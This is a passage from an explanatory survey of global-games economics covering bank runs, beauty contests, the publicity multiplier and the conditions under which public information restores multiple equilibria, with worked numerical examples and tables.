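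A promise of r above 1 insures depositors against needing their money early. Suppose a quarter of them do, R is 2 and r is 1.1. For every unit deposited, the bank pays 0.275 to the early group and keeps 0.725 invested. If the investment succeeds, this becomes 1.45, or about 1.93 for each depositor who waited. Without the bank, depositors would get 1 if they needed the money early and 2 if they could wait and the investment succeeded. A risk-averse depositor who doesn't yet know which group she will be in may well accept a little less if she can wait and the investment succeeds, in return for a little more if she needs the money early.

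The same promise makes a run more likely because it raises the reward for withdrawing, lowers the reward for waiting, and reduces the number of withdrawals needed to empty the bank. At r = 1.1 the bank is empty once 91% of depositors have withdrawn, and at r = 1.2 once 83% have.

To find the run threshold, consider a depositor who can afford to wait and whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. She knows that the quarter who need their money will withdraw, and she thinks every total from 25% to 100% equally likely. She is indifferent when withdrawing and waiting pay the same on average over that range. Goldstein and Pauzner assume that depositors are averse to risk, but the calculation is simpler if depositors care only about the average payoff. With R = 2 and very small noise, their condition then gives:

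| Promised payment r | Withdrawing is best even if others wait when the chance of success is below | Depositors run when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.05 | 53% | 66% |
| 1.10 | 57% | 80% |

When r = 1, depositors run only if the investment is worth less than the bank could get by selling it immediately, so the run does no harm. When r = 1.1, they also run on a bank whose investments have a 75% chance of success, even though they would be better off if everyone who could wait did. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that the threshold also rises with r for risk-averse depositors, as long as the noise is small.

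They then ask what a bank should promise if it takes this into account. Raising r slightly above 1 brings a real gain from insurance. It also adds some runs, but only in states where cashing the investments early is about as good as waiting, so these runs do little harm. In states where people would run anyway, raising r above 1 causes a further loss, because the money runs out before everyone has withdrawn and the last in the queue get nothing. If such states are not too common, the best promise is above 1, and people are better off with the bank than without it. This promise is less generous than the one that would be best if runs never happened, and it still leaves some harmful runs.

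The same conflict between protection and stability appears when a firm borrows from many lenders. In a debt model that Morris and Shin summarise in their survey, each lender decides whether to renew a loan that pays 1 if the firm survives. A lender who pulls out gets collateral worth κ instead, and the firm fails if too many pull out. More collateral protects each lender but also makes pulling out more attractive, so the firm fails under a wider range of conditions. Under the formula in their numerical example, the debt is worth 0.5 with no collateral, only about 0.21 with collateral of 0.15, and 0.5 again with collateral of 0.5.

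A model that gives the probability of a run can also help compare policies. Goldstein and Pauzner mention deposit insurance, which prevents runs, but each bank then bears only part of the cost of its own failure and so has an incentive to promise depositors too much. *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* adapts their approach to bank regulation, with a run threshold that depends on the bank's balance sheet and profitability as well as the deposit contract.

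### When more withdrawals weaken the urge to run

The proof for the investment game assumed that acting never becomes less attractive as more people act. In a bank run, this holds only until the bank runs out of money. With r = 1.1, R = 2 and an 80% chance of success, a depositor expects to lose about 0.45 by withdrawing instead of waiting if 25% of depositors withdraw, but only 0.02 if 75% do. If 91% withdraw, the bank has just run out of money, and she gains 1.1 because withdrawing pays in full and waiting pays nothing. Beyond that point, waiting still pays nothing, but the queue gets longer and her chance of reaching the counter in time falls. If everyone withdraws, her expected gain falls to 1.

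Goldstein and Pauzner therefore needed a different proof. They use the fact that as long as waiting is better than withdrawing, each further withdrawal makes waiting less attractive. As withdrawals increase, the gain from withdrawing then changes from negative to positive only once, even though it later declines.

They first look for equilibria in which everyone who can wait follows the same cutoff. If the cutoff is higher, a depositor whose signal is exactly at it has the same beliefs about how many others will withdraw, but she expects the bank to be in better shape, so waiting is more attractive. She can therefore be indifferent between waiting and withdrawing at only one cutoff. They then check that depositors with signals below the cutoff want to run. Compared with the depositor at the cutoff, someone with a lower signal can rule out some of the best states, where few withdraw and waiting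 is better, but has to allow for some worse ones, where everyone withdraws and running is better.

The second half of the proof rules out equilibria in which people run on some signals, wait on certain lower ones and run again below those. In such an equilibrium, depositors would be indifferent between running and waiting at two different signals. Goldstein and Pauzner show that waiting would always be worth more at the higher of the two, so the pattern can't be an equilibrium. This step requires every signal error within a fixed range to be equally likely.

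Goldstein and Pauzner also need a range of states so good that no depositor runs, whatever the others do. They assume that in these states the investments pay R even if the bank cashes them in early. Alternatively, an outside investor who knew the bank was that sound might buy it and pay its debts. They admit that the second justification is less convincing if the bank stands for the whole world economy, because no outside investor would be left. Without this range, a run in every state is also an equilibrium, and their threshold equilibrium is the only one in which depositors with extremely good signals don't run.

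### What "panic" means when the state fixes the outcome

Goldstein and Pauzner call a run panic-based if depositors would have waited had they believed that the others would wait. This is not panic in the everyday sense of a sudden, irrational fear, because everyone in these models is rational and the state of the bank alone determines whether there is a run. At r = 1.1, the runs in the example are panics when the chance of success is between 57% and 80%. Below 57%, depositors would withdraw even if they believed that the others would wait. By the same test, every attack on the simple peg between 0 and 0.8 is a panic.

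Within the panic range, depositors run because a weak state gives them signals that lead them to expect others to run. The weak state alone would not make running the best choice. In the older models, a sunspot could also create that expectation, but depositors could equally well ignore it if they expected everyone else to. They can't all ignore their signals about the bank, because a depositor with a bad enough signal withdraws, and one with a good enough signal waits, whatever they expect others to do.

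Economists had long disagreed about whether runs come from bad news about banks or from self-fulfilling fear. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, the same run has both causes. Evidence that runs strike mostly weak banks therefore doesn't show that the depositors were right to run, or that the banks would have failed anyway. Telling a panic from a justified run requires knowing what the depositors would have done if each had been sure that the others were staying.

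## Why does a public announcement count for more than the information in it?

In the models of currency attacks and bank runs, people had only private signals. Real speculators also read the same newspapers and hear the same finance ministers. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much weight people give this shared news, using a model that has a single equilibrium however precise the signals are. The model follows a comparison by John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1936 that professional investors resemble entrants in a newspaper competition to pick the prettiest faces, where the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Each entrant does best by guessing what the others will pick, and the others are guessing in the same way.

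### The beauty contest

Take a crowd of traders who each quote a price for the same share. A trader wants her quote to be close to the share's true value, θ, and close to the other traders' quotes. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on being close to the others, and 1 − r is the weight she puts on being close to the truth. Her losses grow with the square of each distance, so her best quote is an average:

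quote = (1 − r) × (her estimate of θ) + r × (the average quote she expects)

She sees a public signal y with precision α and a private signal x with precision β, so her estimate of θ is (αy + βx)/(α + β). Suppose the other traders all put a weight w on y and 1 − w on their own private signals. In a large crowd the private errors cancel out, and the average quote is wy + (1 − w)θ. She doesn't know θ, so she uses her estimate in its place. Her own quote then has a weight of (1 − rw)β/(α + β) on her private signal. In equilibrium she treats the signals as everyone else does, so this weight must equal 1 − w, and solving for w gives

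w = α/(α + β(1 − r))

| Weight on matching others, r | Weight on y if the signals are equally precise | If y is four times as precise | If x is four times as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 89% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 98% | 71% |

At r = 0, the traders weigh the signals by precision alone. As r rises, they give the private signal less weight, and at r = 0.75 they give half the total weight to a public signal only a quarter as precise as their private one.

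When y rises by 1, a trader's private signal would have to fall by α/β to keep her estimate of θ unchanged, and by α/(β(1 − r)) to keep her quote unchanged. The public signal's weight relative to the private signal is therefore 1/(1 − r) times as large in her quote as in her estimate. This factor is 2 at r = 0.5 and 4 at r = 0.75.

The parameter r can arise even when nobody cares about fitting in. Morris and Shin point out that the same equation describes an older model of an economy made up of islands, where θ is the money supply. Sellers on each island supply more when the local price is above the average price they expect elsewhere, and buyers demand more when the money supply seems high compared with the local price. If supply responds with strength b and demand with strength c, the market-clearing price follows the traders' rule with r = b/(b + c).

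### What others expect others to expect

One trader's reasoning illustrates the formula. Suppose the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.5. A newspaper has published a value of 10 for the share, and the trader's own research gives 20, so she estimates that it is worth 15.

She expects the other traders' research to average 15, since that is her own estimate of the truth. But they have also read the newspaper, so she expects their estimates to average 12.5, halfway between the newspaper's 10 and 15. Her guess about what they expect the average estimate to be is even closer to the newspaper's figure.

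| What the trader is estimating | Weight on the public signal | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the share | 50% | 15 |
| The others' average estimate of it | 75% | 12.5 |
| The average estimate that the others expect | 87.5% | 11.25 |
| One layer further | 93.75% | 10.625 |

In general, the weight on her private signal is multiplied by β/(α + β) at each layer, so after enough layers almost all the weight is on the public signal. Her best quote is a weighted average of all the answers, with weights, in order, of 1 − r, (1 − r)r, (1 − r)r², and so on. In this example the average is 13.33, which puts two-thirds of the weight on the newspaper, in line with the formula.

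Most of the effect comes from the first layers of reasoning. A trader who assumed that the others simply quoted their best estimates would average 15 and 12.5, which puts 62.5% of the weight on the newspaper, close to 67%.

The layers differ because a crowd's average belief doesn't behave like one person's belief. A rational person's best guess today of her own estimate tomorrow is today's estimate, a rule called the law of iterated expectations. Average beliefs break this rule, because people's average expectation of the average estimate differs from the average estimate itself. If the rule held for averages, the trader would quote 15. In *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, Allen, Morris and Shin apply the point to traders who hold an asset only briefly and so care more about the next price than the final one. The price on the first day then reflects what traders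 expect the next day's traders to expect, which generally differs from the average forecast of the final price.

*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) identifies a small gap in Morris and Shin's proof that the beauty contest has only one equilibrium. The proof assumes that the contribution of very high layers of expectations about others' expectations shrinks to zero, which could fail if the average action were unbounded. Limiting the range of actions closes the gap.

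*A Single-Judge Solution to Beauty Contests* (2020) offers a shortcut that avoids the layers. It shows that the crowd behaves like one person who cares only about the truth but believes that private signals are less precise than they are. In the proof, given in *Online Appendix for A Single-Judge Solution to Beauty Contests*, Huo and Pedroni divide the variance of every private error by 1 − r. In the trader's case the variance doubles, so the private signal becomes half as precise as the public one, and this imaginary person puts two-thirds of the weight on the newspaper. The result also covers signals that accumulate over time.

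### Partly public signals and well-connected people

The model assumes that every signal is either fully public or fully private, and that every trader is equally concerned with all the others. Economists have relaxed both assumptions. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *On the Sources and Value of Information*, argue that no real information is entirely public or entirely private, because some people miss even a televised speech and others mishear it. In their model, how much people use a signal depends partly on how public it is compared with the other signals available.

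*Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) proposes a general way to compare two information systems. Information is more similar under the first if each person who sees a signal thinks it more likely that any given other person has seen exactly the same one. The paper proves that, for a class of coordination games, information is more similar in this sense if and only if there is a larger set of symmetric equilibria, in which everyone follows the same rule.

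Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, lets each person care more about matching some people than others. In his example, Bob and Carol want to match each other, Ann wants to match only Bob, and nobody tries to match Ann. Suppose public and private signals are equally precise, Bob and Carol each put a weight of 0.8 on matching the other, and Ann puts 0.4 on matching Bob. Bob and Carol then put 83% of their weight on the public signal, and Ann puts 67%. If everyone put only 0.4 on matching others, the figure would be 62.5%. Ann's figure is higher because she wants to match Bob, who relies heavily on the public signal to match Carol. An announcement can therefore have extra influence on people with only weak reasons to coordinate, if the people they want to match have strong ones.

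### When people want to differ

When actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that each person gains less from an action as more people take it, people give the extra weight to private signals instead. Someone who wants an empty beach gains more from a friend's message that the beach is empty than from the same news on the radio, because everyone else who likes an empty beach heard the radio too.

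In Morris and Shin's model of this, each player's best action is the expected state minus ρ times the expected average action, with ρ > 0. The public signal's share of the total weight is then α/(α + β(1 + ρ)), which is the earlier formula with −ρ in place of r. If the signals are equally precise, the public signal gets a third of the weight when ρ = 1, compared with half when ρ = 0.

The idea has been traced to a 1962 paper by Roy Radner on a team of two. The team wants to minimise the sum of the two members' squared errors plus 2q times the product of the errors. When q is above 0, the product term penalises errors in the same direction, which is what a mistake in a public signal causes. If the public and private signals are equally precise and q = 0.5, each member should put 40% of the weight on the public signal, although 50% would give each the best individual estimate.

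Angeletos and Pavan prove the general rule that complementarity tilts behaviour towards public signals and substitutability tilts it towards private ones. They also describe how this changes the crowd's mistakes. If both signals have errors with a standard deviation of 1, these are the typical sizes of two kinds of error in the simple beauty contest and its opposite:

| Case | How far individuals scatter around the average | How far the average is from the truth |
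|---|---|---|
| People want to match (r = 0.75) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| People ignore each other (r = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People want to differ (r = −1) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A public announcement brings the choices of people who want to match each other closer together, but when it is wrong, they all err in the same direction. Whether this makes them worse off depends on how much their agreement is worth to society.

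### A public signal in the investment game

In the beauty contest, people can adjust their quotes by any amount, but depositors and speculators mostly choose between acting and not acting. The investment game has the same two options, and investing pays θ minus the share of others who stay out. When players had only private signals, they invested if their signal was above a cutoff of ½. In the next version of the game, everyone also sees a public signal y.

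Morris and Shin solve this version in their survey. Each player combines the two signals into an estimate of θ and invests if it is above some cutoff k. Because everyone sees the same y, a cutoff for the estimate is also a cutoff for the private signal:

x* = k + (σ²/τ²)(k − y)

When y is above k, a player can invest with a private signal below k, since the public signal makes up the difference.

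Consider a player whose estimate is exactly k. She also expects another player's private signal to be k, give or take √v, where v = σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²) + σ². The first part of v is her uncertainty about θ, and the second is the other player's own error. The other player stays out if his private signal is below x*, and she puts the probability of that at Φ((x* − k)/√v). Investing breaks even for her when this probability equals her estimate, so

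k = Φ(s(k − y)), where s = σ²/(τ²√v)

Without a public signal, a player has no idea whether she is more or less optimistic than the others, but a public signal gives her a clue. If σ = τ = 1 and y = 0.6, the cutoff is about 0.452 for the estimate and about 0.304 for the private signal. A player with a private signal of 0.304 can tell that she is probably among the more pessimistic, because the public signal is so much higher than hers. She therefore expects nearly 55% of the others to invest, which is enough to make investing worthwhile even though she estimates the project's value at less than ½.

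Public signals also bring a group closer to common knowledge. Morris and Shin use a measure due to Monderer and Samet, in which a fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. With private signals alone, it is never common p-belief that θ is above any given number if p is more than 50%. This is because, for any cutoff, a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below it. But if σ = τ = 1 and the public signal is 2, a player with a private signal of 0 estimates θ at 1 and is 79% sure that the other player's signal is above 0. Whenever both private signals are above 0, it is then common 79%-belief that θ is also above 0.

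### The publicity multiplier

If y is exactly ½, it favours neither action, and both cutoffs are ½. Suppose y rises to 0.6, with σ = τ = 1 as before. The signals are equally precise, so a player whose private signal is 0.1 lower has the same estimate as before. If the others kept their old cutoff, she would lower hers from 0.5 to 0.4.

But everyone reasons this way, so each player expects the others to invest more readily. This makes investing more attractive to her, so she lowers her cutoff by another 0.049. Because the others do the same, she lowers it by 0.024 more, then by 0.012, and so on. In total the cutoff falls by about 0.196, to 0.304.

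The publicity multiplier is the actual shift in the private cutoff divided by the shift that information alone would cause. Differentiating the equation for k gives

multiplier = (1 + (τ²/σ²)sφ)/(1 − sφ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at s(k − y). With σ = τ = 1 and y = ½, s is 0.816 and φ is 0.399, so the multiplier is 1.326/0.674, or about 1.97. For a player on the margin, a small improvement in the public signal is worth almost twice as much as the same improvement in her private signal, although the two are equally precise. In a state of θ = ½, the rise in y from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the share who invest from 50% to 58%. Information alone would have raised it to 54%.

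For any σ and τ, the multiplier is largest when y is ½ and the decision is finely balanced. If the public signal were as bad as −0.67, players would need an estimate of 0.9 to invest, and the multiplier would be only 1.33. A player with that estimate is already fairly sure that most of the others will stay out, so a slight change in their cutoff matters less to her.

Szkup (2020), in *Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change*, derives a similar multiplier for attacks on pegs, banks and governments. It equals 1/(1 − m), where m is the amount by which one player's cutoff moves when everyone else's moves by 1. The investment game follows the same rule, with m = 0.491 in the example. Szkup also shows that the multiplier for public signals applies equally to a change in the transaction cost that everyone knows about, and to a change in the reserves behind a peg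 when the multiplier is measured on the threshold at which the peg falls. An announcement moves people by more than its information because they all know that the others have received it, and any other commonly known change is amplified for the same reason.

Morris and Shin suggest that the multiplier explains why financial markets seem to overreact to Federal Reserve announcements. They add that large market players hold conference calls with hundreds of participants, and that these briefings move the market more than giving the same information to one person at a time. They also mention cities that subsidise football stadiums in run-down districts. A firm's return from investing there depends on whether other firms come, so one well-publicised project might attract more firms than its direct benefits alone would.

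Morris and Shin call their evidence anecdotal, and some of it has a simpler explanation. Traders may react strongly to the Federal Reserve because they think it knows more than they do. The model would represent this as a high α, without a multiplier. The conference calls are better evidence if the information really is the same in both cases, because the main difference is then who else has heard it.

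### When private signals are very precise

A 2001 version of the survey contains two statements about precise private signals that do not follow from its own formulas. The first is that the multiplier is very small when private signals are very precise compared with the public one. With τ = 1 and y close to ½, the formulas give these results:

| Private error, σ | Fall in the cutoff from information alone, per unit rise in y | Actual fall | Multiplier |
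|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0029 | 29 |

The survey is right that the actual fall in the cutoff becomes very small as σ shrinks. But the fall due to information alone shrinks faster, so the multiplier, which is the ratio of the first to the second, eventually grows. Well-informed players learn almost nothing about θ from the announcement, but they follow one another's cutoffs more closely, because when private signals are bunched together, even a slight move in the others' cutoff changes how many of them are likely to invest. When σ is 0.1, a player lowers her cutoff by 0.75 for every 1 that the others lower theirs, compared with 0.49 when σ is 1.

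Szkup found the same pattern in regime-change games. As private signals become perfect, the multiplier goes to infinity while the total effect of public information goes to zero. Morris and Shin were right that public information has the most influence when it is precise, but Szkup attributes this to its direct effect on estimates rather than to the multiplier. A large multiplier is therefore a poor guide to how much an announcement will change the outcome. In the investment game, the multiplier also becomes very large at the other extreme, when private signals are almost imprecise enough for the game to have several equilibria again.

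The survey's second statement concerns what happens when both kinds of signal become very precise together. Morris and Shin let τ shrink towards 0 and set σ² = cτ⁴, where c is a constant, so that private errors shrink much faster than public ones. In the limit, players ignore y when they estimate θ. But s approaches √(c/2), which is above 0, so y still affects the cutoff:

k = Φ(√(c/2) × (k − y))

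For c = 1 and a discouraging public signal of ⅓, the survey gives a cutoff of 0.7, but the equation gives about 0.57. A cutoff of 0.7 is correct for c = 4, and inverting the fraction under the square root also produces it for c = 1.

Even with the smaller number, a public signal can decide what people do while hardly changing anyone's estimate of the state. If τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, then c = 1 and the public signal gets only 1% of the weight in each player's estimate. Raising y from ⅓ to ⅔ would then raise the estimates by about 0.003, but it would lower the private cutoff from about 0.57 to about 0.43. If θ is ½, almost every private signal lies between 0.47 and 0.53, so nearly everyone invests when y is ⅔ and almost no one does when y is ⅓.

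This small change in the estimates matters because players compare themselves with one another. After the bad announcement, a player at the cutoff estimates θ at about 0.002 below her private signal. This barely changes her view of the project, but it raises the chance that another player's signal is lower than hers from 50% to more than 56%, because two players' private signals typically differ by only about 0.014. She therefore needs a better project before she will invest, and so does everyone else.

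The public signal has this effect only over a limited range of states, and the range depends on how well informed people are. With σ = 0.01, the choice between these two announcements decides the outcome when θ is between about 0.43 and 0.57. If σ fell to 0.001 while τ stayed at 0.1, that range would shrink to between about 0.495 and 0.505.

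## When does public information make the outcome unpredictable again?

In the investment game with a public signal, players invest if their estimate of θ is above the cutoff k that solves k = Φ(s(k − y)). This equation had one solution in every example so far, but it can have three if the public signal is precise enough. The same announcement can then lead players either to invest or to stay out.

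### The uniqueness condition

Morris and Shin state the condition in terms of γ, which is the square of s:

γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)

If γ is at most 2π (about 6.28), each value of the public signal y has exactly one cutoff, and iterated elimination removes every other strategy. If γ is larger, some values of y have several cutoffs.

A player exactly at the cutoff expects a share Φ(s(k − y)) of the others to stay out. Raising the cutoff gives her a better project, but she expects fewer others to join, because the further her estimate is above the public signal, the surer she is that most people are less optimistic than she is. If raising the cutoff by 0.01 always reduces the share she expects to join by less than 0.01, she can break even at only one point. That share falls fastest when k equals y, at a rate of s/√(2π), which is at most 1 when γ is at most 2π.

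The condition fails if σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, which makes γ about 13.3. With a public signal of ½, the equation has three solutions:

| Cutoff for the estimate of θ | Cutoff for the private signal | Share who invest when θ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.75 | 99% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 2.75 | 1% |

In the first equilibrium, a player invests even if she thinks the project is worth only 0.05. To have such a low estimate, she must have seen a private signal of −1.75, far below the public one. She therefore expects 95% of the other players to have seen higher signals and to invest, which is just enough to make investing worthwhile. In the last equilibrium, a player who estimates the project at 0.95 expects 95% of the others to have seen lower signals and to stay out.

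The middle equilibrium is unstable. If the others lowered their private cutoff by 0.1, each player would want to lower hers by about 0.13, and the cutoffs would keep falling towards −1.75. The publicity multiplier was finite in the earlier examples because each player responded to a change in the others' cutoff with a smaller change in her own.

Even with these signals, there are multiple equilibria only when the public signal is between about 0.43 and 0.57. A clearly good or bad announcement still leaves one equilibrium.

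### How precise is too precise?

The second fraction in γ always lies between ½ and 1, so the first, σ²/τ⁴, does most of the work. In terms of precision it equals α²/β. Private precision therefore has to keep up with roughly the square of public precision:

| Public error, τ | Largest private error, σ, that guarantees one equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 |

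Private signals can be much less accurate than the public one when τ is 1, but they have to be about three times as accurate when τ is 0.1. Whether the outcome is predictable depends on the size of the two errors relative to the payoffs, as well as on their ratio. In this game, a distance of 1 separates the states in which staying out is dominant from those in which investing is dominant.

Morris and Shin also give a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium for other payoffs. If others' actions can matter twice as much as an equal change in the state, private errors must be half as large to meet this condition.

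People can therefore approach perfect information in two ways. If private errors shrink while the public error stays fixed, the outcome becomes predictable. If both shrink in proportion, the old multiple equilibria return. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, showed that the equilibria converge to those of the game with common knowledge if the variance of the public signal falls to zero at more than half the rate at which the variance of the private signals does. The formula for γ gives the same threshold, since γ grows without limit whenever τ² shrinks faster than σ.

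An earlier version, *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium in Co-ordination* (Hellwig, 2000), concluded more bluntly that the case against multiple equilibria is not robust as long as there is some valuable public information. Under the later, more exact condition, a small amount of public information does not bring back multiple equilibria if private information is good enough.

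### Signals with no content

Suppose the evening news also shows a coin toss that has nothing to do with the project. Economists call such a signal a sunspot. Costas Azariadis, David Cass and Karl Shell developed the idea in the early 1980s.

If the equilibrium is unique, the coin changes nothing. The elimination of strategies starts with players whose signals are so good or so bad that they ignore both the other players and the coin. Players in the next round rely only on what the first group will do, and the same holds in each later round. Players therefore use the same cutoff after heads as after tails.

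In the example with three equilibria, the players could base their choice on a public coin toss, using the private cutoff of −1.75 after heads and 2.75 after tails. A player who expects the others to follow this rule does best by following it too. When θ is ½, 99% of players invest after heads and 1% after tails, although the toss provides no information about the project.

*Sunspots in Global Games* (Heinemann and Moradi, 2018) shows that people might even pay for such a signal. In its game, a project pays each investor 1 if enough people invest, and anyone who stays out gets a fixed amount, say ½. If everyone knows how many investors the project needs, there is an equilibrium in which they all pay up to 0.25 to see the coin and then follow it. They would all earn more if everyone invested without buying the signal.

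Heinemann and Moradi also ask what happens if people merely believe that some others follow the coin blindly. In the investment game with private signals only, suppose everyone thinks that 20% of the crowd will invest after heads and stay out after tails. After heads, a player at the cutoff expects these 20% and half of the remaining 80% to invest, which is 60% in total, so her cutoff is 0.4. After tails, she expects only 40% to invest, so her cutoff is 0.6. A player whose signal is between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore follows the coin herself, even if nobody follows it blindly.

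This may matter in currency markets. Heinemann and Moradi cite surveys in which at least 90% of foreign exchange dealers relied on technical analysis, which forecasts prices from past price movements without regard to the economy. A dealer who thinks price charts are worthless still has a reason to look at them if she thinks other dealers trade on them.

### What prices give away

The most influential objection to global games is that markets produce public information from private information, whereas the uniqueness condition treats the precision of public information as fixed.

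Atkeson's *Comment* on Morris and Shin's 2001 paper uses the example of a crowd facing riot police. Rioters get loot if enough people join in and get arrested if too few do. With private signals alone, the crowd wins whenever the strength of the police is below a certain threshold. Now suppose that everyone in the crowd can see the price of a continuously traded asset whose value depends on insurance claims from the riot. If the price is accurate, it has one value when the rioters are going to win and another when they are going to lose. Everyone can infer the outcome from the price, so nobody has any reason to act on a private signal, and the argument for a unique equilibrium "goes out the window". If the price is not accurate, the theory has to explain why.

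Atkeson admits that rioters are unlikely to check asset prices. But currency traders watch forward exchange rates and options, and a bank's depositors can watch its share price. The objection is therefore strongest in the cases the theory was meant to explain.

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) models this. People first trade an asset whose value depends on the state, then decide whether to attack a peg that falls if the share attacking exceeds θ. Random changes in the asset's supply keep the price from revealing the state exactly. With an ordinary public signal, the game has one equilibrium if σ is at most √(2π) × τ², about 2.5τ², which is close to the condition for the investment game.

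The price satisfies this condition only if private information is poor. Traders with precise signals bet heavily on them, so the price responds more to the state and less to the random supply. The typical error in the price is aωσ², where a is the traders' aversion to risk and ω is the typical size of the supply changes. With aω = 1, the model gives these results:

| Private error, σ | Error in the price, τ | Largest σ that would keep the equilibrium unique |
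|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00025 |

Only the first row has a unique equilibrium. Halving the private error cuts the error in the price to a quarter, which reduces the largest private error that the condition allows to a sixteenth. Better private information therefore makes multiple equilibria more likely in this model, the reverse of the result with a fixed public signal. As the noise disappears, any peg with θ between 0 and 1 can either survive or fall.

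The price itself can become unpredictable if the asset's value depends on the attack, as the return on a currency contract does. A higher price discourages people from attacking, and a smaller attack makes the asset more valuable. Over some range, people may then want more of the asset as its price rises, and the market can clear at three prices.

Angeletos and Werning get similar results without a market when people see a noisy public report of how many others are attacking, such as news coverage of queues outside a bank. In this version, people react to what others are doing at the same moment, which ordinary game theory doesn't allow, so they also worked out a version in which some people move early and the rest see a report on them. Hélène Rey had noticed a related problem in a second comment published with Atkeson's. If depositors can see exactly how many people ran on a bank last month,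 they can work out the state of the bank from that number, and public information may become too precise for a unique equilibrium the next time. A policymaker whose choice of policy reveals information can also bring back multiple equilibria.

How much of this carries over to real markets depends on how prices combine traders' information. Angeletos and Werning show that if the asset's value is only loosely related to the strength of the peg and doesn't depend on the attack, the price never becomes precise enough to prevent a unique equilibrium when private signals are nearly perfect.

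Morris and Shin (2005), in *Endogenous Public Signals and Coordination*, replied that the model makes it too easy to learn what everyone knows. If each person has one private signal whose error is independent of everyone else's, a poll of the average opinion reveals the state exactly. But suppose people follow two kinds of news, economic and political, each with an error shared by everyone who follows it. People can't tell from a single average how much of each error it contains, so publishing it doesn't produce common knowledge, however small the individual errors are.

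They expected the same to be true of prices, but found that in Angeletos and Werning's kind of market, the price still reveals everything useful as the noise disappears. Anyone who knew something the price did not reflect would trade on it, and in the limit there is no reason left to trade. Morris and Shin called the result "surprisingly robust" but suspected that it depended on special features of this market, and they noted that actual prices do not seem to reveal so much. Neither side has shown which region real markets fall in. Still, an analyst can't assume a unique equilibrium just because traders are well informed.

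### Which small doubts?

Another objection applies even without public information. Global games replace common knowledge with one particular kind of small doubt, and other kinds can lead to other outcomes. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz (2007) proved a very general version of this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. In a game with many possible outcomes, several actions can survive iterated elimination. If the set of possible payoffs is rich enough, a small change in beliefs can make any one of them the only action that survives. A change is small if it barely alters people's beliefs about the facts, about each other's beliefs, and so on up to some high but finite level.

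Suppose that in the investment game Ann is sure that θ is 0.4, sure that Bob is sure of it too, sure that he is sure that she is sure, and so on for twenty levels. The imagined player at the last level thinks that θ is 2 and invests whatever anyone else does. The player one level before is sure that the other will invest, and so invests at 0.4. The same reasoning applies at each earlier level, up to Ann, who also invests. If the last player instead thought that θ was −1, Ann would stay out. No practical test of her beliefs could distinguish these two cases. In the standard global game with small noise, she would stay out because 0.4 is below ½.

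*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) traces the standard result to players' rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the share of the others she expects to be less optimistic than she is. A uniform rank belief is the Laplacian belief applied to positions in the crowd, so a player who holds it expects half of the others to be less optimistic than she is. According to the summary in *Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2019), the unique risk-dominant outcome follows when everyone is certain that rank beliefs are uniform, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on.

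In the investment game, a player with the lowest estimate at which anyone could sensibly invest expects at most half of the others to join her, because everyone with a lower estimate stays out. She therefore needs an estimate of at least ½. By the same argument in reverse, nobody could sensibly stay out with an estimate above ½.

This rule fails near the end of Ann's chain, where one player is certain that the next is more optimistic. It also fails when public signals are precise. In the example with three equilibria, a player with an estimate of 0.05 expects only 5% of the others to have lower estimates.

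This doesn't refute Weinstein and Yildiz, but it gives the analyst a more concrete question, which is whether people have any idea how their own view compares with everyone else's. The analyst can often answer that, whereas nobody can measure twenty levels of belief. When people do have some idea, the case for a cutoff of ½ is weak.

### Why a sudden shock can do more than a slow decline

Morris and Yildiz use rank beliefs to explain why behaviour sometimes shifts suddenly. In their model, the investment game repeats, and everyone knows the previous state. Each player sees her own return from investing, which changes because of a shock common to everyone and a shock of her own. She can't tell how much of the change came from each.

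They assume that the common shock has fat tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not as rare as under a normal distribution, while individual shocks have thin tails. A player whose return falls slightly thinks part of the fall is her own bad luck and most others are doing better. If her return collapses, she concludes that almost all of the fall must be common to everyone. She then has little idea whether she is doing better or worse than the others, and her rank belief moves back towards one half.

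The table shows this for normal individual shocks with a standard deviation of 1. In one column the common shock is fat-tailed (Cauchy with a scale of 1), and in the other it is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Size of the fall in a player's return | Share of others she expects to be doing worse, fat-tailed common shock | The same share, normal common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 34% |
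| 2 | 29% | 21% |
| 5 | 38% | 2% |
| 12 | 45% | almost 0% |

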